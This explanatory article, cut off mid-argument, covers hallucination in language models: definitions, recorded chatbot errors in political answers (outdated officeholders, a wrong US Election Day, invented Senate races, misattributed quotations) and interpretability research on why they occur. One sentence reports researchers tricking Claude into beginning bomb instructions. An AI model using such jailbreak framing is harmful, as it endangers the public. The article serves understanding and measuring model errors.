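# Hallucination in language-model output: wrong officeholders and other factual substitutions in political text

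## What hallucination and factual substitution mean

A language model hallucinates when it generates a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by its source. Some hallucinations are entirely invented, such as a court case that never took place. Others are a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence. In political text, that detail is often a name. For example, the model may name a former minister as the current one, or assign a real politician someone else's office. Researchers have used the term for machine-written text since the late 2010s but have not agreed on what it covers, so teams using different definitions can report very different error rates for the same text.

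### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters.

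Suppose the text so far is "The health minister is". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. No step compares the sentence with a list of officeholders. The name is chosen because it is a likely continuation, and likely names are usually but not always right.

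The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone, without looking anything up. That knowledge thins out at the training cutoff, the date after which there is little or no training text. A model with a cutoff in September 2025 has no parametric knowledge of a minister taking office that November.

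Many chatbots therefore use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, often by web search, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's output probabilities then depend on the documents too. Retrieval can supply recent news, such as an appointment made this morning. It also creates new sources of error, because the documents may be old or wrong and the model may write something they do not contain.

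The other way a system can avoid a false answer is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by outputting "I don't know". Models do not reliably abstain even when asked to. In May 2025, Kalai's team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Errors against a source and errors against the world

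The first definitions of hallucination compared a system's output with its source text, not with the facts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. It says a summary contains a hallucination if the article doesn't support some stretch of its words. It calls the hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the article and extrinsic if it adds material from outside.

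One of their articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This hallucination is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't call him a former mayor. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", and the "Nigel" is extrinsic. The journalist's own summary dated the election to 2016, which is also extrinsic because the year, though correct, doesn't appear in the article.

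Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the answers were judged against facts about the world instead. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) summarises a widely used 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues that keeps both standards. A factuality hallucination departs from known facts, either by contradicting them or by asserting something that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text, or the rest of the answer.

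Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and count an output as an error if it contains one or more plausible falsehoods. They also mention another common definition, under which a hallucination is an output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. If the training data contained no errors, the choice of definition would hardly matter, because a false statement could not be grounded in entirely true text. But real training data contain mistakes and outdated statements, and a model that repeats one is hallucinating under the first definition but not the second.

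Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) build on the rival definition in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta. They argue that judging factual correctness requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial, whereas judging consistency requires comparing the output with what the model had to work with. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so HalluLens draws its questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

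Bang and colleagues keep the old labels but redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data and "intrinsic" as inconsistent with the input. In summarization, they class any statement absent from the input as intrinsic, including a correct year missing from the article, which Maynez and colleagues class as extrinsic. Alansari and Luqman label "Charles Dickens" as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* an intrinsic error, even though their example involves no supplied document. A figure for "extrinsic hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

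Liu and colleagues try to put all of this into one scheme. Let C(y) be the set of separate factual claims in an output y, written in response to an input x. The output is a hallucination if and only if

∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T(x, c) = false,

that is, if at least one claim comes out false. The function T returns true, false or unknown, and its verdict depends on choices that the tester has to make: a reference world, which fixes what is true; a view, which fixes how much of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy, which settles which source wins when sources disagree. Suppose a user pastes in an old article and asks who the health minister is. If the article is the reference world, the old name is correct. If the reference is the government's current list, the same name is a hallucination.

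This makes hidden assumptions visible, but it does not supply the reference world. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark, uses artificial settings such as chess positions, where the state of the board determines whether each claim is true. There is no equally complete reference for politics. For open questions, Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and versioned reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. A test about officeholders therefore has to fix a date.

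Their commentary also sets aside confident guesses that a model produces because training rewarded guessing, and classes them as incentive errors. Kalai and colleagues treat such guesses as central to the problem. The formula, however, cannot distinguish them from other errors because it uses only the claims in the output, so a wrong guess about a minister counts under either account.

### Factual substitution

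A factual substitution is a hallucination that replaces a correct detail with a wrong one of the same kind, usually a name, office, place or date. Suppose this sentence is true in a fictional country: "On 4 March 2026 the health minister, Ines Varga, presented the hospital bill to parliament." Varga succeeded Tomas Hale in November 2025. A language model could get the sentence wrong in several ways, such as by naming Hale as the minister.

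- "On 4 March 2026 the health minister, Tomas Hale, presented the hospital bill to parliament." The name is wrong, though Hale exists and once held the post.
- "On 4 March 2026 the finance minister, Ines Varga, presented the hospital bill to parliament." The person is right and the office is wrong.
- "On 4 May 2026 the health minister, Ines Varga, presented the hospital bill to parliament." Only the date is wrong.
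- "On 4 March 2026 the health minister, Daniel Orsk, presented the hospital bill to parliament." No politician called Daniel Orsk exists.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish eleven types of hallucination in *HAD*, their detection system, and several fit here. Orsk is a fabricated entity. The wrong office and the wrong date look like factual recall errors, where a single fact is incorrect. Hale looks like a factual inference error, a class that includes confusion between individuals or periods. Recall and inference errors are hard to tell apart, because a reader can't tell from the finished sentence whether the model mixed up two ministers or lacked information about the new one. The team's own detector often confused the two classes. If the user had supplied an article with the correct details, all four sentences would instead count as contradictions of the input, which belong to a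 separate branch of the taxonomy.

An invented quotation from Varga would also be a hallucination, of a kind that Xu and colleagues call fictional attribution. It would not be a substitution, because it adds a claim without replacing one.

### Borderline cases

Definitions agree about Daniel Orsk. They disagree about the cases in this table, which shows whether each would count as a hallucination.

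| Case | No support in the supplied text (Maynez and colleagues) | Plausible but false (Kalai and colleagues) | Inconsistent with input or training data (Bang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded answer, no document supplied | Does not apply | Yes | No |
| Error copied from the training text | Does not apply | Yes | No |
| Error copied from a supplied document | No | Yes | No |
| True detail missing from the document in a summary | Yes | No | Yes |

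A superseded answer was once true but is now out of date, like "Tomas Hale is the health minister" in 2026. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. They consider the answer wrong but not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. That rule is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether a model reproduces what it learned, but it suits readers badly, since they get the wrong minister whether or not the error is called a hallucination. For political text, it is better to count superseded answers as errors and report them separately, because fresher information can correct them but may not correct an invented name.

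The definitions differ in the same way on errors copied from training data. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if anything in the training data supports it. Kalai and colleagues discuss the same errors under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and a copied falsehood is still false. When the user supplies a document, the source-based rule can class a factually correct output as a hallucination. In another HalluLens example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues class this answer as an intrinsic hallucination.

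Maynez and colleagues called a true but unsupported detail a "factual hallucination" and were willing to accept it where it improved a summary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*. They use "procedural hallucination" for an answer whose statements are all true but have no support in the training data, because they consider its correctness a coincidence. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a detail that the source neither confirms nor contradicts is classed as unknown, so it is not counted as a hallucination unless the tester's rules treat everything absent from the source as false.

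The measured rate of hallucination depends on whether true but unsupported content counts. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles from each of four systems of the period. For the best system, 73.1% of summaries had unsupported content. This includes the 7.8% of its summaries that were nevertheless true, and excluding them lowers the rate to 65.3%. Summaries by BBC journalists had a higher rate of unsupported content, 76.9%, because journalists put background knowledge into their opening sentences, so the figure does not show that three quarters of the BBC's introductions were false.

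The effect can be larger for questions about officeholders. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers given without any supplied document, six are out of date, three repeat a mistake in the training text, four have no basis anywhere, two are lucky guesses, and the rest are correct and well supported. The error rate is 13% if errors are false answers. It is 6% if errors are answers without support in the training data, because this includes the lucky guesses but not the outdated or copied answers. Li and colleagues would count all 15 answers in these four categories.

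A deliberate falsehood differs from a hallucination in intent. If a campaign worker asks a chatbot for a false story about Varga and gets one, the system has done what the user wanted. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, lists such disinformation under a separate risk and limits the term to cases where someone explicitly intends to deceive. Alansari and Luqman describe hallucinations as typically unintended by designer and user. The phrase "plausible falsehood" includes no condition about intent, but Kalai and colleagues exempt requests for fiction. The same false sentence can therefore be disinformation in one conversation and a hallucination in another, so an auditor needs the prompt to tell which it is.

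### The dispute over the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, a meaning that Li and colleagues trace to the psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol. Language models have no senses, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their hallucinations bear little resemblance to the human experience. NIST prefers "confabulation", which it defines as confidently presented content that is erroneous or false, including output that strays from the prompt or contradicts an earlier statement in the same context. In a footnote, NIST records complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. The same complaint could also be made about "confabulation", because in human psychology the term describes people filling gaps in memory with false recollections.

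A more radical proposal is the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without regard for truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* presents the case, which the same writers first made in 2024 in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They argue that "hallucination" suggests a system that tries to represent the world and sometimes fails, when it never tries at all. Liu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that a hallucination reveals an inaccurate internal picture of the world. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activations carry signals about whether its statements are accurate, which is evidence against complete indifference to truth. The term is also impractical for counting errors, because its proponents use it to describe how a model produces text and apply it to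 true outputs as much as to false ones.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms, even as metaphors, because they think chatbot mistakes should not be compared to the workings of the human mind. They have a point about the metaphor. The argument for keeping "hallucination" is that Liu and colleagues judge the word too entrenched for a ban or a replacement to be realistic, and most of the research that measures these errors uses the term. As a technical label, it need not imply that a machine perceives anything.

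## Recorded substitutions in political text

News organizations and election researchers have asked chatbots political questions, checked the answers and published dozens of the clearest errors. The answers date from December 2024 to autumn 2026 and came from eight companies' products. The errors concern who holds an office, when an election takes place, which race a candidate is in, or who said something.

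### Former officeholders named as current ones

Many of the examples come from a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters asked four AI assistants about the news and requested that the assistants use material from the journalist's own outlet where possible. The EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems.

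Four of the seven offices in the table below come from that study. The Scottish and British cases come from an earlier BBC test described in Tech.co's *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain "Significant Issues"*, and the American case comes from Reuters' *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion* (2025).

| Office | Name in the answer | Actual holder | When the person named left office | System and date of answer |
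|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minister of Scotland | Nicola Sturgeon | John Swinney | March 2023 | Copilot, December 2024 |
| UK prime minister | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer | July 2024 | ChatGPT, December 2024 |
| US president | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 20 January 2025 | Meta AI, 23 January 2025 |
| Pope | Francis | Leo XIV | 21 April 2025 (died) | ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, 28–30 May 2025 |
| German chancellor | Olaf Scholz | Friedrich Merz | May 2025 | ChatGPT, May or June 2025 |
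| NATO secretary general | Jens Stoltenberg | Mark Rutte | October 2024 | ChatGPT, May or June 2025 |
| Belgian justice minister | Paul Van Tigchelt | Annelies Verlinden | February 2025 | Gemini, May or June 2025 |

All seven answers were once correct but out of date, so a reader who searched for the name and the office would find many genuine pages that seemed to confirm the answer. The German broadcaster DW, whose questions produced the answers about Scholz and Stoltenberg, notes that Merz had become chancellor only a month earlier.

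Several of these people had also held their posts for a long time, including Stoltenberg, who led NATO for ten years. But the error can also involve someone with a short tenure, such as Van Tigchelt, who was justice minister for less than a year and a half. The wrong name is not always the immediate predecessor's. Copilot named Sturgeon as first minister instead of Swinney, although Humza Yousaf had served between them.

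An old web page can explain an error like that. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) describes another Copilot answer from the same BBC test. When asked for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, Copilot used a BBC live page from 2022 as its only source. Sturgeon was first minister then, so an answer drawn from that page could easily present her as still in office.

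The errors about the pope are harder to excuse, because "Who is the Pope?" leaves little room for misunderstanding. The cardinals had elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025. On 28 May, ChatGPT answered the Finnish broadcaster Yle in Swedish that Francis was the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church. On 29 May, Gemini also named Francis when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked, and suggested looking for NOS articles about his pontificate. On 30 May, Copilot answered NOS that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April, citing the Dutch Wikipedia article about him for both statements.

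Meta AI contradicted itself in a similar way. Three days after Trump's inauguration, Reuters asked it to name the president. It named Biden, and its next sentence gave the date Trump took the oath. An attentive reader could catch both errors without following the news, because the current pope must be alive and Biden could not still be president after Trump took office.

ChatGPT's answer about the pope contradicted a source it cited. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the errors that the BBC and the EBU published alongside their study, that source contained the correct information about Leo. A second link in the answer led to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which has nothing to do with the papacy. A reader who saw the two citations but opened neither would have trusted the answer more than it deserved.

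### Old dates and old situations

An outdated answer can also describe an earlier election instead of the latest one. In June 2025 the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Copilot who had won the legislative elections. Copilot described the 2024 election, although Portugal had voted again in May 2025. RTP's question gave no year, so an account of the earlier vote looked like a complete reply. The same alliance came first both times, so such an answer could name the right winner and still give the wrong results.

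The Canadian broadcaster CBC also received an answer from Copilot that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. The answer accurately reflected its source, a CBC story from 2023, so it is not a hallucination by the source-based definition, even though it was out of date.

In May 2025, two assistants treated Donald Trump's election to a second term as something that might or might not happen, although he had already won it. Gemini did so when Radio France asked whether he could run for a third term, and it cited a White House page that had the correct information. ChatGPT made the same mistake in an answer to RTP. The mistake affects the rest of the answer because the US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so whether Trump can run again depends on whether he has already won twice.

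Errors in voting dates are more likely to cause harm. In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models on voting rules in ten US states for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation. They reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, instead of 3 November, in two answers.

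The wrong date, 4 November 2026, is one day after the election. It is a Wednesday, and federal elections in the United States always take place on a Tuesday. A voter could have spotted the mistake by checking a calendar, but one who trusted the date would have found the polling station closed. The 2025 elections were held on 4 November, but it is unclear from the output whether the model carried over that date or miscounted. The source of the error is clearer in other cases in the study, such as when DeepSeek V4 Pro gave dates from the 2024 election.

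### Real candidates in the wrong race

Each entry in a voter guide combines an office, a district, a year and several names, and a chatbot can substitute a wrong detail for any of them. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (The Washington Post, 2026) tested six chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections, using addresses in every US county.

For an address in Wyoming, Anthropic's Claude listed a US Senate race between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova, under an opening line about what it could "confirm". Wyoming did have a Senate race in 2026, but neither of them was running in it. Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer, and Cordova was running for superintendent of public instruction, the state's top education post. Checking only that both people were candidates in Wyoming that year would not have revealed the error.

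Google's AI Mode made two errors in an answer about a Maryland address. It placed the address in the state's 5th Congressional District instead of the 4th, and it reported that Steny Hoyer, the Democrat who represented the 5th, was facing an unnamed Republican challenger. Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. The candidates in the 5th were Adrian Boafo, a Democrat, and Chris Chaffee, a Republican.

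Hoyer appears in the answer only because it gives the wrong district, so correcting the district would remove him from the guide. Correcting only the candidates would leave the voter with an accurate description of a race they could not vote in. The answer would count as one error in a tally of wrong answers and at least two in a tally of false claims.

Sometimes the wrong district came from a web page. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a small voter-information site and repeated its error about the county's congressional district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, who told the reporters he was "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the page. ChatGPT reproduced its source accurately, as Copilot had with the old story about NATO, but the Georgia page was wrong from the start.

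The Post's headline says that the chatbots "invented races". ChatGPT told a Missouri voter about a US Senate election, although neither of Missouri's Senate seats was on the ballot in 2026. Amazon's Alexa listed a race for the seat of Chuck Schumer, a New York senator whose term runs until January 2029. Both seats exist and voters fill them every six years, so the errors are closer to a wrong date than to the invention of a politician like Daniel Orsk. They were plausible because most states did have a Senate race in 2026.

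### Words credited to the wrong speaker

An accurate quotation can still mislead if it is attributed to the wrong person. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, it answered that President Volodymyr Zelensky had described the deal as "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, had actually said this, and the source that ChatGPT cited attributed the words to her. Zelensky was better known and his country had signed the deal, so nothing in the quotation would make a reader suspect another speaker.

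Other answers attributed statements to a news organization instead of the person it had quoted. Copilot credited ZDFheute, the news service of the German broadcaster ZDF, with an analysis of how climate change had raised the risk of fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. SVT's reviewer called this "deeply troubling" because the broadcaster itself had not criticized him.

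Models can also misquote a speaker they have correctly identified. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, the former Canadian prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war", but he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's reviewer suspected that the wording came from news reports that Trudeau had denounced a "stupid" trade war. If so, ChatGPT had merged his words with a journalist's summary of them.

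Perplexity changed a European Parliament statement that the criteria for Turkey to join the EU "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet". Both endings fit the sentence and sound critical of Turkey, but the change replaces the EU's position with a judgment of Turkey's record.

### Wrong offices, places and rules

Some answers name the right person but the wrong office. When LRT asked Perplexity how long Vladimir Putin had been president, it answered 25 years, which includes four years when he was prime minister. According to LRT's reviewer, the error likely came from a source that said Putin had ruled the country for 25 years. Changing "ruled" to "been president" looks like a harmless paraphrase, and most readers would probably accept it.

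When the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked ChatGPT about the change of name to the "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, ChatGPT wrote about the Persian Gulf instead. The error also affected its explanation, which described the new name as a display of American influence and a gesture of support for US allies in the region. That makes some sense for the Middle East but none for the Gulf of Mexico. The Persian Gulf has its own naming dispute, since several Arab states call it the Arabian Gulf, so the mix-up is easy to believe.

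Errors about territory are less conspicuous. In the BBC's test of December 2024, ChatGPT and Perplexity described rises in the energy price cap as applying to the whole United Kingdom. The cap does not cover Northern Ireland, and Tobitt notes that the BBC articles the chatbots cited made this clear. In 2026, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several chatbots still presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

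Models can also get one element of a law wrong. In an answer to the BBC, Gemini described a new ban on the sale and supply of disposable vapes as a ban on buying them. In an answer to Czech Radio, Perplexity described surrogacy as prohibited under Czech law, which neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. Gemini also listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods taxed under Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. Fentanyl was the stated reason for the tariffs, which were meant to punish the two countries for failing to stop trafficking in the drug.

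### Why the sentences look normal

In nearly every case the wrong detail is the same kind of thing as the right one, so correcting it would usually leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Scholz and Merz are both German politicians who have been chancellor, and 3 and 4 November are both plausible dates for an American election. Any reader would have noticed if ChatGPT had named Berlin as the German chancellor, but a sentence that names a former chancellor has nothing wrong with its grammar. The tone doesn't reveal the errors either. Claude presented its false Senate race in Wyoming as confirmed, and the three assistants that named Francis used the plain style of an encyclopedia.

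The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* applies the word "hallucination" to fabricated facts and to invented sources or links. It lists the answer about Francis under out-of-date information, Putin's 25 years under entities and relations, and Svyrydenko's quotation under speaker attribution. These categories help developers trace causes, but a count of hallucinations under that definition would miss most of the substitutions described here.

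Collected cases show which kinds of error occur but not how often, because editors choose clear, striking examples and rarely print the correct answers. A reviewer is also more likely to notice a wrong pope than a wrong deputy minister, so errors about obscure officials are probably underrepresented. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt only once and warn that the same model can give a materially different answer the next time, so even Muse Spark's two wrong Election Days don't show how many voters would have seen the error.

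The products also change. Amazon stopped Alexa from producing voter guides after the Post's reporters contacted the company, so the same request might no longer produce the error about Schumer's seat. Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of questions, a dated version of each system, and a count of every answer, including the correct ones.

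## How a model comes to write the wrong name

Suppose the fictional country of Ines Varga and Tomas Hale also has a fisheries minister, Petra Lunde. She has held the post for ten years, but few people write about her. The agriculture minister, Jonas Reit, is in the news every week. A user asks a chatbot without web search who the fisheries minister is, and it answers, "The fisheries minister is Jonas Reit." The training cutoff does not explain this error, which can happen even if every sentence about the two ministers in the training text was true.

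### From the question to a name

The model first turns each token of the question into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then revises these lists in turn, and parts of the layers called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. The model predicts the next token from the list for the prompt's last token, so any information the weights hold about Lunde has to reach that list to affect the answer.

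*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced this route in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Early attention heads gathered the pieces of a name at its last token. Later heads extracted facts about the named person or thing and moved them to the end of the prompt. To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on a prompt with a familiar name, copied some of the internal values into a run with an unfamiliar name, and measured how far this restored the original prediction.

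Those prompts gave a name and asked for a fact about it, while a question about an officeholder gives the office and asks for the name. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a closer case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognizable concept. Features for Texas became active first, and the model then combined them with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

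To answer a question about the fisheries minister, the model probably has to combine country and office in a similar way. If the link from that combination to Lunde is weak, the information at the end of the prompt may amount to little more than "a minister in this country", which fits Reit just as well. The direction of the question can also matter. Kalai and colleagues list causes of hallucination proposed by other researchers, including the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". A model that has seen "Petra Lunde is the fisheries minister" might therefore give her office when asked about her, but not her name when asked about the office.

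Suppose the model gives Reit a probability of 30% and Lunde, the correct name, 20%, with the rest spread over many other names. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, every user gets Reit. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, one user in five gets Lunde, and someone who asks several times may get several different answers. A name usually takes more than one token, and the first token largely determines the rest, so after "Jonas", "Reit" is almost certain.

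The rest of the answer then depends on the chosen name. If the user wants a paragraph about the minister, the model will probably continue with Reit's party, home town and career, all of which may be accurate. Anthropic found a strong tendency to stay consistent when researchers tricked Claude into starting to give instructions for a bomb. Features that promote grammar and coherence led it to continue the sentence, and it refused only after finishing it, even though it had a much stronger reason to stop than a wrong name would provide.

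### Rare facts and better-known rivals

Models recall prominent facts better than obscure ones. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested this on US Supreme Court decisions, measuring each case's prominence by its place in the citation network. The models hallucinated less about more prominent cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, though not for Llama 2, the relationship changed sharply at around the 90th percentile of prominence, which suggests that these models favored the most famous decisions even among Supreme Court cases. The models did best on cases from the second half of the 20th century and did poorly on very old and very new ones.

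These models are long out of date, so the results are useful for the pattern, not the error rates. Citation counts also only approximate how often a case appears in training text. Still, politicians differ in prominence at least as much as court cases do, and a junior minister in a small country is among the least prominent.

Rarity explains why the model fails to produce "Lunde", but not why it produces "Reit" instead. One explanation is knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because "North Korea" influenced the answer more than "singer" did.

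The team's formal version has two groups of statements. Both share some words, such as "The … minister is". In the common group the distinguishing word is "agriculture" and the answer is Reit, and in the rare group the word is "fisheries" and the answer is Lunde. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains "fisheries" and the model answers Reit. The team measures it with a relative hallucination rate,

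R = (how often the common answer follows the rare prompt) ÷ (how often it follows the common prompt).

If the model answers Reit to 90% of questions about agriculture and 30% of questions about fisheries, R is one third.

Real training text is too messy to count every way of stating a fact, so Zhang and colleagues made up their own. They assembled statements from randomly sampled tokens and trained models on them from scratch. These models had no outside knowledge to confuse them and no false statements to copy. The researchers then varied the ratio P of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1 and held everything else constant. R rose in line with the logarithm of the ratio:

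R(P) = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5:1 to 10:1 adds as much error as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Reit therefore doesn't have to be world-famous to displace Lunde, because the first few multiples of extra coverage already do much of the damage.

The rate also rose when the distinguishing part made up a smaller share of the prompt. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven words, "singer", distinguishes the person from other famous North Koreans. In "The deputy fisheries minister is", only one of the five words, "deputy", distinguishes the deputy from the minister, so the law predicts that models will often name the minister instead.

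The third factor was model size. Surprisingly, larger models overshadowed more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bigger models compress their training data more efficiently and fold rare facts into common patterns. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. The two findings are compatible because R covers only facts that compete with a similar, more common fact, so a larger model may have a higher R and still make fewer errors overall. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have. The logarithmic rise also can't continue forever. A model is unlikely to answer Reit more often for fisheries than for agriculture, so R should level off near 1.

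Some evidence also comes from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues examined Olmo, an open model whose training corpus is public, and found that more frequent facts tended to overshadow less frequent ones. They also designed a way of choosing tokens that hides parts of the prompt, compares the resulting predictions, and boosts whatever the hidden words contributed. This improved factuality by 27.9% on their own test of overshadowing, without further training. For some of these errors, then, the model had the information it needed, but a stronger association outweighed it.

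### Familiar names and suppressed refusals

A model that can't recall Lunde could still avoid the error by declining to answer. Whether it declines seems to depend partly on how familiar the question looks.

Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and asked the model for facts about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown. Both features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. The "unknown" feature was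 also more active on 283 songs released after the training cutoff.

The features affect whether the model refuses or answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities, and without intervention it refused some of them. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly all of them, while removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the "known" feature led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also made later attention heads attend less to a name, so it interfered with recall as well as encouraging refusal. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

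Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku a few months later. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which switch the circuit off, but the circuit stays on for an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin played chess.

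This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a little-known researcher. When asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, who is famous in the field, it named a well-known paper on image recognition that he had not co-written. The familiarity of Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough made the model refuse.

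The political equivalent would be asking who Jonas Reit's first chief of staff was. That question mentions a familiar person but asks for the name of an unfamiliar one, and the model can easily supply a name. Our question about the fisheries minister mentions no person, so any false sense of familiarity would have to come from the country or the office. Neither study traced a question like that. The mechanism is consistent with the error, but the evidence for it comes from questions about athletes and researchers.

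Partial knowledge may be riskier than none. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model asked a question in Māori. If it has learned no Māori, it can decline, but if it has learned some, it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Similarly, a model with no information about a country's government may be safer to ask than one that has learned the names of only half the cabinet.

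Ferrando and colleagues added the features at about twice the strength of the model's normal activity at that point, so their experiment shows that the features can control refusal, but not how much they usually do. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The model's answers also don't reliably reflect these signals. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones.

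Models can also fail to refuse a question when nothing in it is familiar. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each model gave a different invented expansion, and none of the answers was "I don't know."

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Kalai's team makes a statistical argument that doesn't depend on features or attention heads. It starts from the idea that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling whether a statement is true.

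Let V be the set of valid plausible statements and E the set of plausible errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements. Suppose half the statements in a test pile come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random from E. Any language model can sort this pile by labeling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labeling it an error otherwise. Let err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") be the share of the pile that the model mislabels.

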